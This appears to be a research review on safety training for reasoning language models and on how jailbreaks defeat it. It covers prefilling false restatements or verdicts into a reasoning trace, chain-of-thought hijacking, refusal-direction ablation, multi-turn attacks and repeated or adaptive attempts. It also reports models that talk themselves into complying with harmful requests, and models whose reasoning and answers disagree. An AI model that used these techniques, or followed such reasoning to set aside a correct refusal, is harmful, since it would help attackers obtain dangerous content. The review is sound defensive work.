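A false restatement of the request may not be enough to mislead a model trained with SafeKey. The real request stays in the context, and Zhou and colleagues found that SafeKey left the key sentence's attention to the request about the same. One of the two safety heads reads the request and the restatement together, so training also strengthens the safety signal in the request. Even the head that reads only the restatement uses hidden states that the model computed after reading the request, so the hidden states for a false restatement could still carry information about the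 real request.

The attention result also supports the argument only weakly, because a passage can receive more attention without influencing the output more. Query-mask modelling, the objective that relies most on the restatement, contributed much less to SafeKey's safety gains than the heads did.

However, SafeKey's training does not deliberately pair a harmful request with a false restatement, so the model gets no planned practice at noticing that the two disagree. There appears to be no published test of whether this lack of practice matters, so the argument remains a hypothesis.

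An experiment could settle this question by comparing SafeKey with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Researchers would give both models the same harmful requests, prefilling the trace once with an accurate restatement of the request and once with a falsified one of similar length. Each prefill would stop before the key sentence, so the model would have to write that sentence itself. The researchers would record whether the key sentence was safe and whether the answer was harmful.

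With r for the refusal rate, the main comparison would be

D = [r_SafeKey(accurate) − r_SafeKey(false)] − [r_fine-tuned(accurate) − r_fine-tuned(false)].

A positive D would mean that falsification lowers SafeKey's refusal rate more than the fine-tuned model's, but SafeKey could still be the safer model. If SafeKey's rate fell from 98% to 75% and the fine-tuned model's fell from 90% to 70%, D would be 3 percentage points, yet SafeKey would refuse more often in both conditions. The results would show that SafeKey had made the model more vulnerable in absolute terms only if SafeKey refused less often than the fine-tuned model with the false restatement.

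The experiment would also need a control for inserted text that fits badly, since Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore such insertions. The control could be a restatement of an unrelated harmless request. Running the two SafeKey objectives separately would also help, because the argument implies a larger loss from query-mask modelling than from the safety heads.

### Prefilling the opening of a safety check

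The closest published test is in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to summarise the answer they would give, compare the summary with a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final response. The method, called ReSA, is based on the premise that a jailbreak prompt can disguise a harmful aim, but the planned answer tends to reveal it. The training set has about 80,000 examples.

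For the prefilling test, Cao and colleagues supplied the opening of this safety check and an empty summary. The inserted text is closer to a falsified restatement than a false verdict, because it removed the plan the model was supposed to examine and contained no verdict. The table shows the share of safe responses from the Llama 3.1 8B version on StrongReject's 313 requests. The counts of unsafe responses are calculated from the published rates.

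| Prompts | Safe, no prefill | Safe, with prefill | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 99.36% | 98.72% | 2 to 4 |
| PAIR, written against GPT-4o-mini | 89.78% | 78.27% | 32 to 68 |
| PAP (persuasive rewriting) | 96.81% | 95.85% | 10 to 13 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 99.36% | 97.76% | 2 to 7 |
| Average or total | 96.33% | 92.65% | 46 to 92 |

Cao and colleagues describe the average loss of 3.68 percentage points as a small decrease, which it is relative to the safety rate, but the number of unsafe responses doubled. Most of the increase came from the PAIR prompts, and the other changes are small enough to be due to chance. The PAIR result may understate what an adaptive attacker could do, because the prompts were optimised against another model.

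The attack was also limited to the user's prompt. Cao and colleagues appended the text there, so it imitated the opening of the model's output but was not part of that output. Li and colleagues found that text at the end of a prompt was much less effective than the same kind of text in the output. Cao and colleagues did not test a attacker who runs the model and could write a finished verdict directly into the safety check.

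ReSA had a higher average safety rate with the prefill than the other defences had without it. STAIR-DPO, which trains models to reason about safety before answering, averaged 90.34% without a prefill. But the other defences were not tested with an equivalent prefill, so the results cannot show which method resists prefilling best.

Cao and colleagues propose rejecting any prompt that contains ReSA's special markers. A hosted service could do this with little overhead. The same filter could catch forged verdict tokens in a prompt, but it would not stop someone who runs the model on their own machine.

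### Unsafe traces with safe answers

A model that accepts false reasoning in its trace may still refuse in its answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, call any mismatch between the two "deceptive safety alignment", whether unsafe reasoning precedes a safe answer or safe reasoning precedes an unsafe one. Despite the name, the study measures only whether the trace and answer agree, not whether the model intends to deceive.

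The study uses three measures. The safety-aware rate is the share of traces with at least one sentence that recognises the harm and uses it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. The safety score is the share of safe final answers. For the mismatch rate, a trace counts as safe (r = 1) if it has such a sentence or if a separate safety model judges the whole trace safe. With s = 1 for a safe answer, the rate is

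DSAR = average of 1[r ≠ s],

where the bracket contributes 1 if the trace and answer disagree and 0 otherwise. In a check of 100 responses, the automated classification matched the majority human label 92 times. Only five of those responses fell into the automated category of safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, so the check says little about its accuracy there.

A low DSAR does not mean a model is safe, because an unsafe trace followed by an unsafe answer counts as agreement. A false safety conclusion placed in the trace could also distort the measure. If the trace contained only a calm statement that the request was acceptable, the safety model might rate it as safe. A harmful answer would then count as safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, even though the reasoning was fake.

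The prefills in the study were harmful plans, mostly written by a weakly aligned model, and contained no deliberate safety verdicts. On StrongReject, they reduced Gemma4-8B's safety-aware rate from 89.1% to 52.1% but its safety score only from 99.4% to 97.4%, so its DSAR rose from 5.8% to 37.4%. GPT-OSS-20B barely changed on any measure. DSAR rose for all five models on SafeChain's harmful prompts and for four of them on StrongReject. The exception was the 14B distilled R1 model, whose traces and answers both became less safe.

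Gemma's result suggests that some models reassess the request when they start the answer, whatever the trace contains. This supports the objection that the real request still matters after a falsified passage. However, a harmful plan contains plenty of dangerous material for the model to detect, and a false verdict may contain none.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states and found that harmful and harmless requests were much easier to tell apart at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. In a two-dimensional projection for the 14B model, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 8.5 to 59.1. But they made the model skip its reasoning to measure the answer stage, so the result shows how separable the requests are without a trace. A trace with a false conclusion might make them less separable.

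### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Their remedy, SARA, also rewards early recognition of harm in the trace. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × R_trace × (1 − k/N) + ½ × R_answer,

where R_trace and R_answer are safety scores from 0 to 1, N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the first safety-aware one. If there is no such sentence, k equals N. Suppose that R_trace is 0.8, R_answer is 1, and a trace of 20 sentences first recognises the harm after five. The reward is then 0.8. A trace that never recognises the harm earns 0.5 if the answer is fully safe.

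The table compares SARA with other training methods on StrongReject after the same kind of prefill. RECAP uses reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The 8B model here is a newer R1 distillation based on Qwen3, not the 8B model from SafeKey's experiments.

| Training | 8B, safety-aware traces | 8B, safe answers | 14B, safety-aware traces | 14B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
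| None | 53.4% | 87.9% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| STAR-1 | 35.5% | 88.2% | 32.9% | 47.3% |
| SAFEPATH | 27.2% | 81.5% | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% | 99.0% |
| SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 77.0% | 95.9% |

SAFEPATH halved the 8B model's rate of safety-aware traces, which fits the concern that training a pivot can leave a model more vulnerable when an attacker overwrites the pivot. On the 14B model, SAFEPATH slightly improved both measures. These SAFEPATH models were trained on 2,000 prompts, far more than Jeung and colleagues used for their 8B model, so they may not behave like the originals.

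RECAP and SARA were trained on prefills made the same way as the test prefills. When SARA was trained without such prefills, its safety-aware rate was still 62.9% on the 8B model and 76.4% on the 14B model. The judge that rewarded safety-aware sentences in training also scored them in the evaluation, but SARA's advantage over RECAP on the 8B model was similar under two other judges.

SARA trains a model to make its answer agree with its reasoning, which could make the model more likely to follow a false safety conclusion that an attacker places in the trace. RECAP's models gave safe answers slightly more often than SARA's, even though they recognised the harm in fewer of their traces. This does not establish that SARA increases the risk, but a test with false safety conclusions in the trace should compare the two methods.

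*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a jailbreak that targets the safety reasoning of large reasoning models. When Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues tested this attack, the original models gave safe answers 16% of the time. SAFEPATH raised this to 22% on the 8B model but lowered it to 14% on the 14B model. SARA reached 52% and 56%, close to RECAP's 50% and 56%, so supervising the trace added little in this test.

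### False conclusions without inserted text

Models can also produce false safety conclusions themselves. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes reasoning models that do this after further training on harmless maths or coding tasks. The models may recognise that a request is harmful but then restate it with an invented innocent reason. For example, they may assume that someone asking how to steal card details is a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach found that models appeared to perceive the request as less harmful after such reasoning, and that including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data countered the problem.

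ReSA models write both a planned answer and a verdict on it, which makes it possible to count related errors. Cao and colleagues measured how often the plan was harmful but the model labeled it safe. The rate was 0% for plain harmful requests, 7.99% for PAIR prompts, 1.28% for PAP and 0.32% for DeepInception, an average of 2.40%.

These percentages are shares of all prompts, including those with harmless plans. In a separate evaluation, plans for PAIR prompts averaged a safety score of 0.78 out of 1. If that means about 22% of the plans were harmful, the model approved more than a third of those. This estimate is rough, because an average score may not match the share of harmful plans, and the two evaluations may have used different judges or base models.

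A check can also fail because the plan describes the coming answer too favourably. One of Cao and colleagues' examples is a role-play prompt about how to sabotage an aircraft's navigation system. The model summarised its planned answer as a creative solution that avoided harmful actions, then approved it. Llama Guard 3 classified the final response as unsafe, although Cao and colleagues considered its potential for harm negligible.

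## Hijacking the trace through the prompt

When the attacker controls only the prompt, the model writes its own pivot, so pivot training still applies. The training works only if the model writes a safe pivot despite the unfamiliar prompt and the rest of the trace follows that pivot.

### Missing, mistaken and abandoned pivots

A pivot is missing if the model starts the task without judging whether the request is harmful. It is mistaken if the model judges a harmful request to be harmless. It is abandoned if the model recognizes that the request is harmful but complies anyway.

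In the flatmate example, a model with a missing pivot would go straight to explaining how messaging apps store conversations. With a mistaken pivot, the model might assume that the flatmate has agreed. With an abandoned pivot, it would object to the breach of privacy but explain how to read the messages several paragraphs later.

These failures affect different terms of the earlier formula, refusal rate = p·s + (1 − p)·u. Missing and mistaken pivots lower p, the probability of a safe pivot. Abandonment lowers s, the refusal rate after a safe pivot. With the invented values p = 0.95, s = 0.98 and u = 0.10, the model refuses 93.6% of harmful requests. If a prompt lowers s to 0.60 without changing p, the refusal rate falls to 57.5%, and training that raised p to 1 would increase it only to 60%.

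Pivot training mostly affects p. SafeKey addresses both missing and mistaken pivots by training the key sentence and strengthening the safety signal behind it. SAFEPATH's primer mainly addresses missing pivots, since it raises the subject of safety without giving a verdict. SafeKey's training data show refusals following safe pivots, which may raise s, but they do not deliberately include arguments for complying that the model must then resist. In principle, Reasoning-to-Defend and Safe Trigger protect better against abandonment because the model judges safety again later.

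### The refusal signal in a growing trace

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that prompts alone could make leading commercial and open-weight reasoning models comply with most harmful requests. Their measurements inside open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-14B, suggest what a defence would have to preserve.

They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average hidden state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The refusal component is then

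R = h · v,

where h is the hidden state at the last input token and v is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Removing this direction from the hidden states raised attack success on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the hidden states on harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. Large changes along this direction can therefore switch refusal on or off in Qwen3-14B.

The researchers next cut traces to six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. R fell as the trace grew for harmful requests, most strongly in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues call this weakening "refusal dilution".

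They also measured attention to the harmful request. If H is the set of tokens in the request, P the tokens in the harmless part of the prompt, and α_t the attention from the last response token to token t, the attention ratio is

Σ_{t in H} α_t / Σ_{t in P} α_t.

This ratio declined as traces grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, mainly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40. The harmful request must therefore have lost attention faster than the rest of the prompt, although the word "dilution" suggests that the whole prompt loses attention evenly. If the two sums had fallen in proportion, say from 0.10 and 0.40 to 0.05 and 0.20, the ratio would have stayed at 0.25. A defender might therefore be able to train the model to keep attending to the request, without shortening the trace. Zhao and colleagues suggest this, along with monitoring the refusal component, but did not test either.

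The causal evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Because the researchers controlled the length, the experiment is good evidence that these longer traces lowered R. They did not vary the topic of the added reasoning, so a long trace that kept returning to the danger might have a different effect. Disabling the attention heads whose ratio fell most with length lowered R more than disabling the same number of random heads, so the selected heads help maintain the signal. However, the researchers measured the effect on R and not on the model's answers. A more direct test would restore R at the end of a long trace and count how many refusals return.

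The importance of R may also vary between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed refusal directions from four reasoning models. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in earlier work on chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%, so the intervention also impaired reasoning.

### SafeKey on jailbreak prompts and long conversations

SafeKey's closest tests are 250 single-message jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and a set of 143 multi-turn attacks. The table shows the harmfulness rate. As with the prefilling results, the 95% intervals treat the two models' results as independent samples.

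| Test | Model size | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeKey | Reduction from fine-tuned to SafeKey | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 7B | 70.0% | 42.0% | 22.4% | 19.6 points (11.6 to 27.6) | 47% |
| WildJailbreak | 8B | 72.8% | 27.6% | 18.0% | 9.6 points (2.3 to 16.9) | 35% |
| WildJailbreak | 14B | 56.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | 10.0 points (3.7 to 16.3) | 48% |
| Multi-turn | 7B | 42.0% | 44.8% | 37.8% | 7.0 points (−4.4 to 18.4) | 16% |
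| Multi-turn | 8B | 42.7% | 48.3% | 39.9% | 8.4 points (−3.1 to 19.9) | 17% |
| Multi-turn | 14B | 37.1% | 37.1% | 30.8% | 6.3 points (−4.7 to 17.3) | 17% |

On WildJailbreak, SafeKey removed between a third and a half of the failures that fine-tuning had left. Its gain on multi-turn attacks was proportionally much smaller, and although it was positive at every model size, every interval includes zero. Ordinary fine-tuning did not help against multi-turn attacks. At 8B, it raised the number of responses with the top harm score from 61 to 69, and SafeKey lowered it to 57, four fewer than the original model. The other 86 SafeKey responses still averaged about 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, so many of them were not clear refusals.

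A separate group also found that SafeKey helped on WildJailbreak. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of 8.5%, 4.9% and 7.3% for SafeKey on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 20.0%, 13.2% and 16.8% for STAR-1. The paper appears to have swapped SafeKey's WildJailbreak and PAIR results, because SafeKey's PAIR figures are impossible with the 82 prompts that other rows imply. If so, SafeKey's WildJailbreak rates were 13.2%, 10.4% and 10.4%, still below STAR-1's. Ri and colleagues found that STAR-1 did better than SafeKey on Qwen3-8B, but they averaged WildJailbreak with FORTRESS and counted compliance rather than harmful content.

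SafeKey also lowered the 8B model's accuracy on GPQA science questions from 57.3% to 41.9%, a much larger drop than expected from its original evaluation. For SAFEPATH, Chen and colleagues measured a fall on WildJailbreak from 64.4% to 32.8% with the 7B distilled R1 model.

### Why the gain shrinks in long conversations

Zhou and colleagues link the small multi-turn gain to the very long attack context and propose building reasoning data for such conversations. SafeKey's training may not have covered them.

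The restatement may also be less informative, because the last message in a conversation can look innocent. If the model restates only this message, SafeKey's key sentence has little information to draw on. The results for the two objectives are compatible with this. On the 7B model, query-mask modelling alone left the multi-turn rate at 45.5%, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, while the safety heads, one of which also takes the request itself as input, lowered it to 37.8%.

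Refusal dilution is another possible explanation, but Zhao and colleagues lengthened the trace, not the conversation. Length alone is probably not enough to make models respond unsafely. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models mostly still responded safely to explicit harmful requests in contexts of 64,000 tokens, but did so far less often when they had to infer the harmful aim. This suggests that long conversations often cause missing or mistaken pivots because they make the danger harder to recognise.

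The test set was also unusually hard. Zhou and colleagues combined multi-turn attacks developed against Llama 3 8B with others that had succeeded against the original 8B distilled R1 model. If the replayed conversations included those models' replies, the tested model also had to change course after an assistant had apparently already gone along with the attack.

### Danger recognised, then set aside

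Mao and colleagues tried to measure how often models comply despite recognising harm. They ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, used Llama Guard to identify harmful answers, and had another language model check whether the early part of each trace showed recognition of the risk. It did in nearly 80% of the harmful cases they analysed, and in 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

Across five models, 57% to 59% of these overrides relied on the idea that a warning would make the answer acceptable. Another 37% to 41% reinterpreted the user's aim as innocent, and the rest involved faulty logic. The figures probably overstate how often models abandon a correct pivot, because a trace that mentions a privacy risk and immediately proposes a disclaimer may never have turned towards refusal.

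A model's reasoning can also override its recognition of harm without any attack. Yong and Bach, who studied this as self-jailbreaking, found that models had correctly recognised the harm in more than 85% of the traces where they then reasoned their way into complying with a plain request. In one 7B model, the researchers could restore refusals by strengthening the internal representation of harmfulness just after the model justified complying.

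### The loss of the signal at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, located a loss even later. They trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, using the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each example. With hidden state h_j at position j, its refusal score is

P(refusal | h_j) = σ(W · h_j + b),

where W and b are learned weights. The probe used 256 training examples and was over 95% accurate on held-out ones.

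The researchers then used it to score every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In poorly aligned models, the score rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that closes the trace before the answer. In better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning, the drop was small or absent. This drop is sudden and internal, unlike AdvChain's snowball effect, which is a gradual decline in the text.

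The high score before the drop does not prove that the model was going to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals to harmful requests and ordinary answers from general chat, so it may partly detect a harmful topic. A high score in the middle of a trace might therefore mean that the model has detected danger, even if it is already going to comply. The SafeToken study used a different measure and found a drop at the first generated token in the same 7B and 8B distilled models, so the two studies may be measuring different parts of the decision.

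Interventions support Yin and colleagues' account more directly. The team identified attention heads that lowered the score at the closing marker. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success in poorly aligned models below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the score fall less and increased refusals.

Because disabling heads can damage other abilities, the researchers also tried a repair through training. For each example, they calculated

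MS = I − I′,

where I is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and I′ is the score after the drop. A score that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gives 0.7. They fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest values, from a pool of about 40,000.

| Training | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
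| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Full pool | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the small set achieved most of the full pool's reduction in attack success and lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions slightly less. However, the main comparison has no random set of 700 examples, so the benefit of selecting examples by the drop is uncertain. The comparison also omits over-refusal, and the training pool came from WildJailbreak, one of the two safety tests.

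### Can a correct early pivot survive?

The written trace can help a model keep refusing when its internal refusal signal weakens. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that the 8B distilled R1 model had refused and pushed its hidden states towards compliance. The model then complied with at most 43% of the requests when it kept its original trace, 70% when it had no trace, and 94% when it rewrote the trace under the same push.

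This suggests that the effect depends on when the signal weakens. If it drops only after the model has finished a trace that argues for refusal, that text may still lead the model to refuse. If it weakens during the reasoning, the model may write a justification for complying, and the early pivot then has to outweigh everything written after it. The experiment used one model and an artificial intervention, so it does not show how often either happens under a real attack.

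SafeKey's lower WildJailbreak rates could come from more safe pivots, fewer abandoned ones, or both, and there appears to be no published measurement of the refusal signal at the end of a SafeKey trace. Researchers could estimate s by taking WildJailbreak traces with a safe key sentence and counting how many still end in a harmful answer. Grouping the traces by length would show whether s falls as more reasoning separates the pivot from the answer.

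A later check is a more direct remedy. Mao and colleagues' Safety Backtrack keeps the model's faulty reasoning and adds a self-check of it before the answer. The training loss covers only the self-check and the answer, so the model learns to correct the error without learning to produce it. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 38.8% to 8.0%. When the loss also covered the faulty reasoning, the rate was 22.4%, which supports the earlier concern about AdvChain's objective.

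Safety Backtrack also barely changed average reasoning accuracy (80.8%, compared with 81.3% for the original model). Reasoning-to-Defend, which also checks repeatedly, lowered accuracy to 61.4%. But Mao and colleagues built their training data from 15,000 harmful requests, compared with SafeKey's 1,000, so their results cannot show how much of the safety gain came from putting the check at the end.

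## Static and adaptive evaluation

SafeKey and SAFEPATH did well on their developers' tests, but most of the attacks in those tests came from existing collections or from work on other models. A determined attacker would study the defended model before choosing an attack.

Let D be the defended model, and let an attack a be any way of presenting a harmful request, including a prefill. A static evaluation measures

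R(D, a) = share of requests for which a draws a harmful answer from D.

An attacker who can choose from a set of attacks S achieves

R(D, S) = share of requests for which at least one attack in S draws a harmful answer from D.

R(D, S) can never be lower than R(D, a) for any attack a in S. A high rate on a static test therefore proves that a weakness exists, but other attacks may still succeed when the rate is low. An adaptive evaluation cannot cover every attack either, so it also underestimates the risk, though usually by less. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that developers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works and try hard to defeat it.

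### Four grades of test

Fixed and transferred attacks are static, while optimised and pivot-aware attacks are adaptive. A fixed attack, such as a plain harmful request or a prompt from a published jailbreak collection, is the same for every model. Researchers develop a transferred attack on another model, usually one without the defence, and replay it on the defended model. An optimised attack changes in response to the defended model's behaviour. A pivot-aware attack targets the point where training put the pivot or, if the method has no fixed pivot, the step where the model corrects itself.

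These grades are not a strict order of difficulty, because a pivot-aware attack may be a single untuned sentence and an optimised attack may search without knowledge of the pivot. The hardest test would combine knowledge of the pivot with a search for attacks on the defended model.

SafeKey's prefills and multi-turn attacks are transferred attacks, because they come from the original 8B model and Llama 3 8B. For the multi-turn attacks on the original 8B model, Zhou and colleagues started from 50 harmful goals and kept only the conversations in which the attack succeeded.

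Keeping only the attacks that succeeded against the original model makes that model look worse relative to the others. Suppose two models each fail on 30% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If researchers keep only the attacks that succeed against model A, then A fails on nearly all of them and B still fails on about 30%, although the two are equally vulnerable. SafeKey's improvement over the original 8B model may therefore look too large on these tests. Its improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is more trustworthy, because neither trained model was used to select the attacks.

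The table sorts the tests of pivot-trained models, including tests by other groups. For comparison, it also includes ReSA, AdvChain and RECAP, the last of which trains models on flawed prefilled traces (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*). The last column lists attacks for which it is uncertain which model they were developed against, such as PAP and PAIR in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

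| Method | Fixed | Transferred | Optimised on the defended model | Pivot-aware | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKey | StrongReject, JailbreakBench, WildChat, WildJailbreak, FORTRESS | 20-token prefills, multi-turn attacks | None | None | PAP, PAIR |
| SAFEPATH | StrongReject, BeaverTails, WildJailbreak, DAN, Jailbreak Trigger, translated requests, generic prefill | Harmful plans as prefills | PAIR (probably) | None | H-CoT |
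| SafeToken | StrongReject, WildJailbreak | None | None | None | GCG |
| PreSafe | StrongReject | None | None | None | None |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | Hand-written jailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak | None | None | None | Two other sets of jailbreak prompts |
| Intervened preference optimisation | StrongReject, JailbreakBench | None | None | None | PAP, PAIR |
| Safe Trigger | Harmful requests, WildJailbreak | None | None | None | Other jailbreak prompts |
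| ReSA | StrongReject, DeepInception | PAIR prompts written against GPT-4o-mini | None | Opening of the safety check | PAP |
| AdvChain | StrongReject, SafeUnlearning prompts | Corrupted traces | None | None | None |
| RECAP | StrongReject, WildJailbreak, FORTRESS, CodeAttack, ReNeLLM | Flawed traces from a 1.5B model | None | Replacement of the whole trace, repeated resets | GCG |

SAFEPATH's generic prefill overwrites the primer, but it does not count as pivot-aware. Jeung and colleagues put it at the start of the trace because reasoning models separate the trace from the answer, not to look for a weakness in their own method. No published test appears to optimise an attack on a SafeKey model or aim one at its key sentence.

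### Trying again

The simplest way to adapt is to repeat the attack after a refusal. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The table applies this to the 8B model's rates on SafeKey's prefilling test.

| Tries | SafeKey | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 32.8% | 56.1% |
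| 10 | 73.4% | 93.6% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 99.6% |

SafeKey halves the success rate of a single try, raising the average number of tries per success from about four to about eight. Under these assumptions, a patient attacker still usually gets through.

Repeating the same attack ten times could be expected to succeed on at most 73% of items, which is the rate if every try has an independent 12.4% chance of success. The 12.4% is an average over 121 items, and some are probably much easier to attack than others. Such differences always lower the success rate of repeated tries. If half the items were immune and the other half had a 24.8% chance per try, ten tries would succeed on about 47%. If the model always failed on the same 15 items and never on the others, ten tries would still succeed on only 12.4%. Repeating the attack doesn't help if the software always picks the most probable token, because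 the model then gives the same response every time.

This limit does not apply to an attacker who changes the attack after each refusal. The attacker can learn something from each failure about what triggers refusals, so the next attempt may have a better chance than the first.

### SAFEPATH against fixed and refined prompts

SAFEPATH reports results for both a fixed attack and one that adapts to refusals. On 300 DAN prompts, attack success was 8.3% for the 7B model and 5.7% for the 8B model. With PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, the rates were 27.5% and 26.3% on 80 AdvBench requests. The difference is about 20 percentage points for both models, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 29 points for the 7B model and 11 to 31 for the 8B.

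Jeung and colleagues describe PAIR as a loop in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, reads the response of "the target model" and revises the prompt. They do not explicitly state that they ran this loop on the defended models, but the natural reading is that they ran it separately on each model in the comparison. PAIR would then be the only optimised attack on a pivot-trained model in the table. If they instead optimised the prompts against the original models and replayed them on the defended ones, the attack was transferred, and a search on SAFEPATH itself might succeed more often.

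PAIR's search was also short, with only three iterations per request. Assuming it sends one prompt per iteration, part of its advantage over DAN may come from having three tries. An attack with DAN's success rate and three independent tries would succeed on 23.0% of requests for the 7B model and 16.1% for the 8B. By this calculation, repetition could account for about three quarters of the difference at 7B and half at 8B. The rest might come from PAIR's revisions or from differences between the requests used to test the two attacks.

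Jeung and colleagues also adapted three defences from ordinary chat models to the 8B model. Task Arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Negative Preference Optimization trains the model to make harmful answers less likely. Circuit Breakers alters the internal states that lead to harmful text. The table gives attack success rates.

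| Defence | DAN | Jailbreak Trigger | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 50.8% | 95.0% |
| Direct Refusal | 66.7% | 38.8% | 88.5% |
| SafeChain | 57.0% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
| Task Arithmetic | 35.0% | 25.3% | 88.8% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 33.0% | 18.5% | 91.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 83.0% | 22.5% | 93.8% |
| SAFEPATH | 5.7% | 2.0% | 26.3% |

Negative Preference Optimization reduced DAN's success rate by almost 50 points, to 33.0%, but PAIR's by less than 4, to 91.3%. Three independent tries at 33.0% would succeed on about 70% of requests, so repetition alone does not explain PAIR's higher rate. Anyone who tested this defence only with fixed prompts would have greatly overestimated it. These results may not show the three defences at their best, because Jeung and colleagues built the harmful training data themselves and fine-tuned with Negative Preference Optimization for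 only 20 iterations.

SAFEPATH kept much more of its protection under PAIR than any other method, but Jeung and colleagues list the attack success rate of over 25% as a limitation and say that the method remains vulnerable to highly optimised attacks.

### SafeKey and intervened preference optimisation under PAP and PAIR

Luo and colleagues compared SafeKey and intervened preference optimisation with their own method, CRAFT. CRAFT uses reinforcement learning to move the model's hidden states during reasoning towards those of safe traces, and rewards agreement between the hidden states and the final answer. They tested the methods on plain StrongReject requests and on the same requests under two attacks, PAIR and PAP, the second of which rewrites requests persuasively.

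The table gives the average over these three conditions. The trace figure is the share of traces that GPT-4o judged harmful. The answer figure is the StrongReject score, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1. Lower is better for both.

| Training | 8B distilled R1, traces | 8B distilled R1, answers | Qwen3-4B, traces | Qwen3-4B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.495 | 0.610 | 0.429 |
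| STAR-1 | 0.219 | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| SafeKey | 0.343 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.083 |
| Intervened preference optimisation | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.158 | 0.071 |
| CRAFT | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.063 |

Intervened preference optimisation did better than SafeKey in every column. SafeKey also did worse than STAR-1 in three of the four columns, although it extends STAR-1's recipe and had beaten ordinary fine-tuning in its developers' tests. SafeKey's results were similarly mixed when it was retested on other base models.

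Averaging the three conditions hides the effect of the attacks. On plain requests from JailbreakBench, SafeKey scored 0.000 on the 8B model. If its score on plain StrongReject requests was also close to zero, its scores under PAP and PAIR must have averaged about 0.35 to produce the overall score of 0.233. The same assumption gives about 0.22 for STAR-1 and 0.16 for intervened preference optimisation. Results on plain requests alone would give no reason to prefer one of these methods to another.

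Luo and colleagues took the three conditions from an earlier study. They do not state which model PAIR targeted. They assume an attacker who can optimise prompts while watching the model's outputs, but acknowledge that CRAFT has not yet been tested against fully adaptive attacks on its hidden-state mechanism.

### Is AdvChain's test adaptive?

Under the grades used here, AdvChain's "adaptive" test was a transferred attack, because it gave every model the same corrupted traces and nobody changed them after seeing how a defended model responded.

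The test is closer to a pivot-aware attack for methods such as STAR-1, which train only on safe traces, than for AdvChain, which Zhu, Wu and colleagues had trained on inserted thoughts of the same kind. An adaptive test of AdvChain would have to target the model's correction of these thoughts, or search for inserted thoughts that it fails to correct.

"Adversarial" needs a similar qualification when it describes AdvChain's training. In adversarial training as image researchers use the term, the attacker responds to the model throughout. With θ for the model's weights, the objective is

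minimise over θ: average over x of [maximum over a in S of loss(θ, a(x))].

Adaptive training searches for new attacks that still work each time the model improves. AdvChain instead minimises the ordinary loss on 1,000 examples that the teacher model wrote beforehand, so the mistakes in them do not become harder as the model learns to correct them.

### RECAP

Peng and colleagues began by having four distilled R1 models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning traces by the least safe model in the family, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The average share of safe answers fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. The researchers attribute the drop to reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers but seldom starts from bad reasoning.

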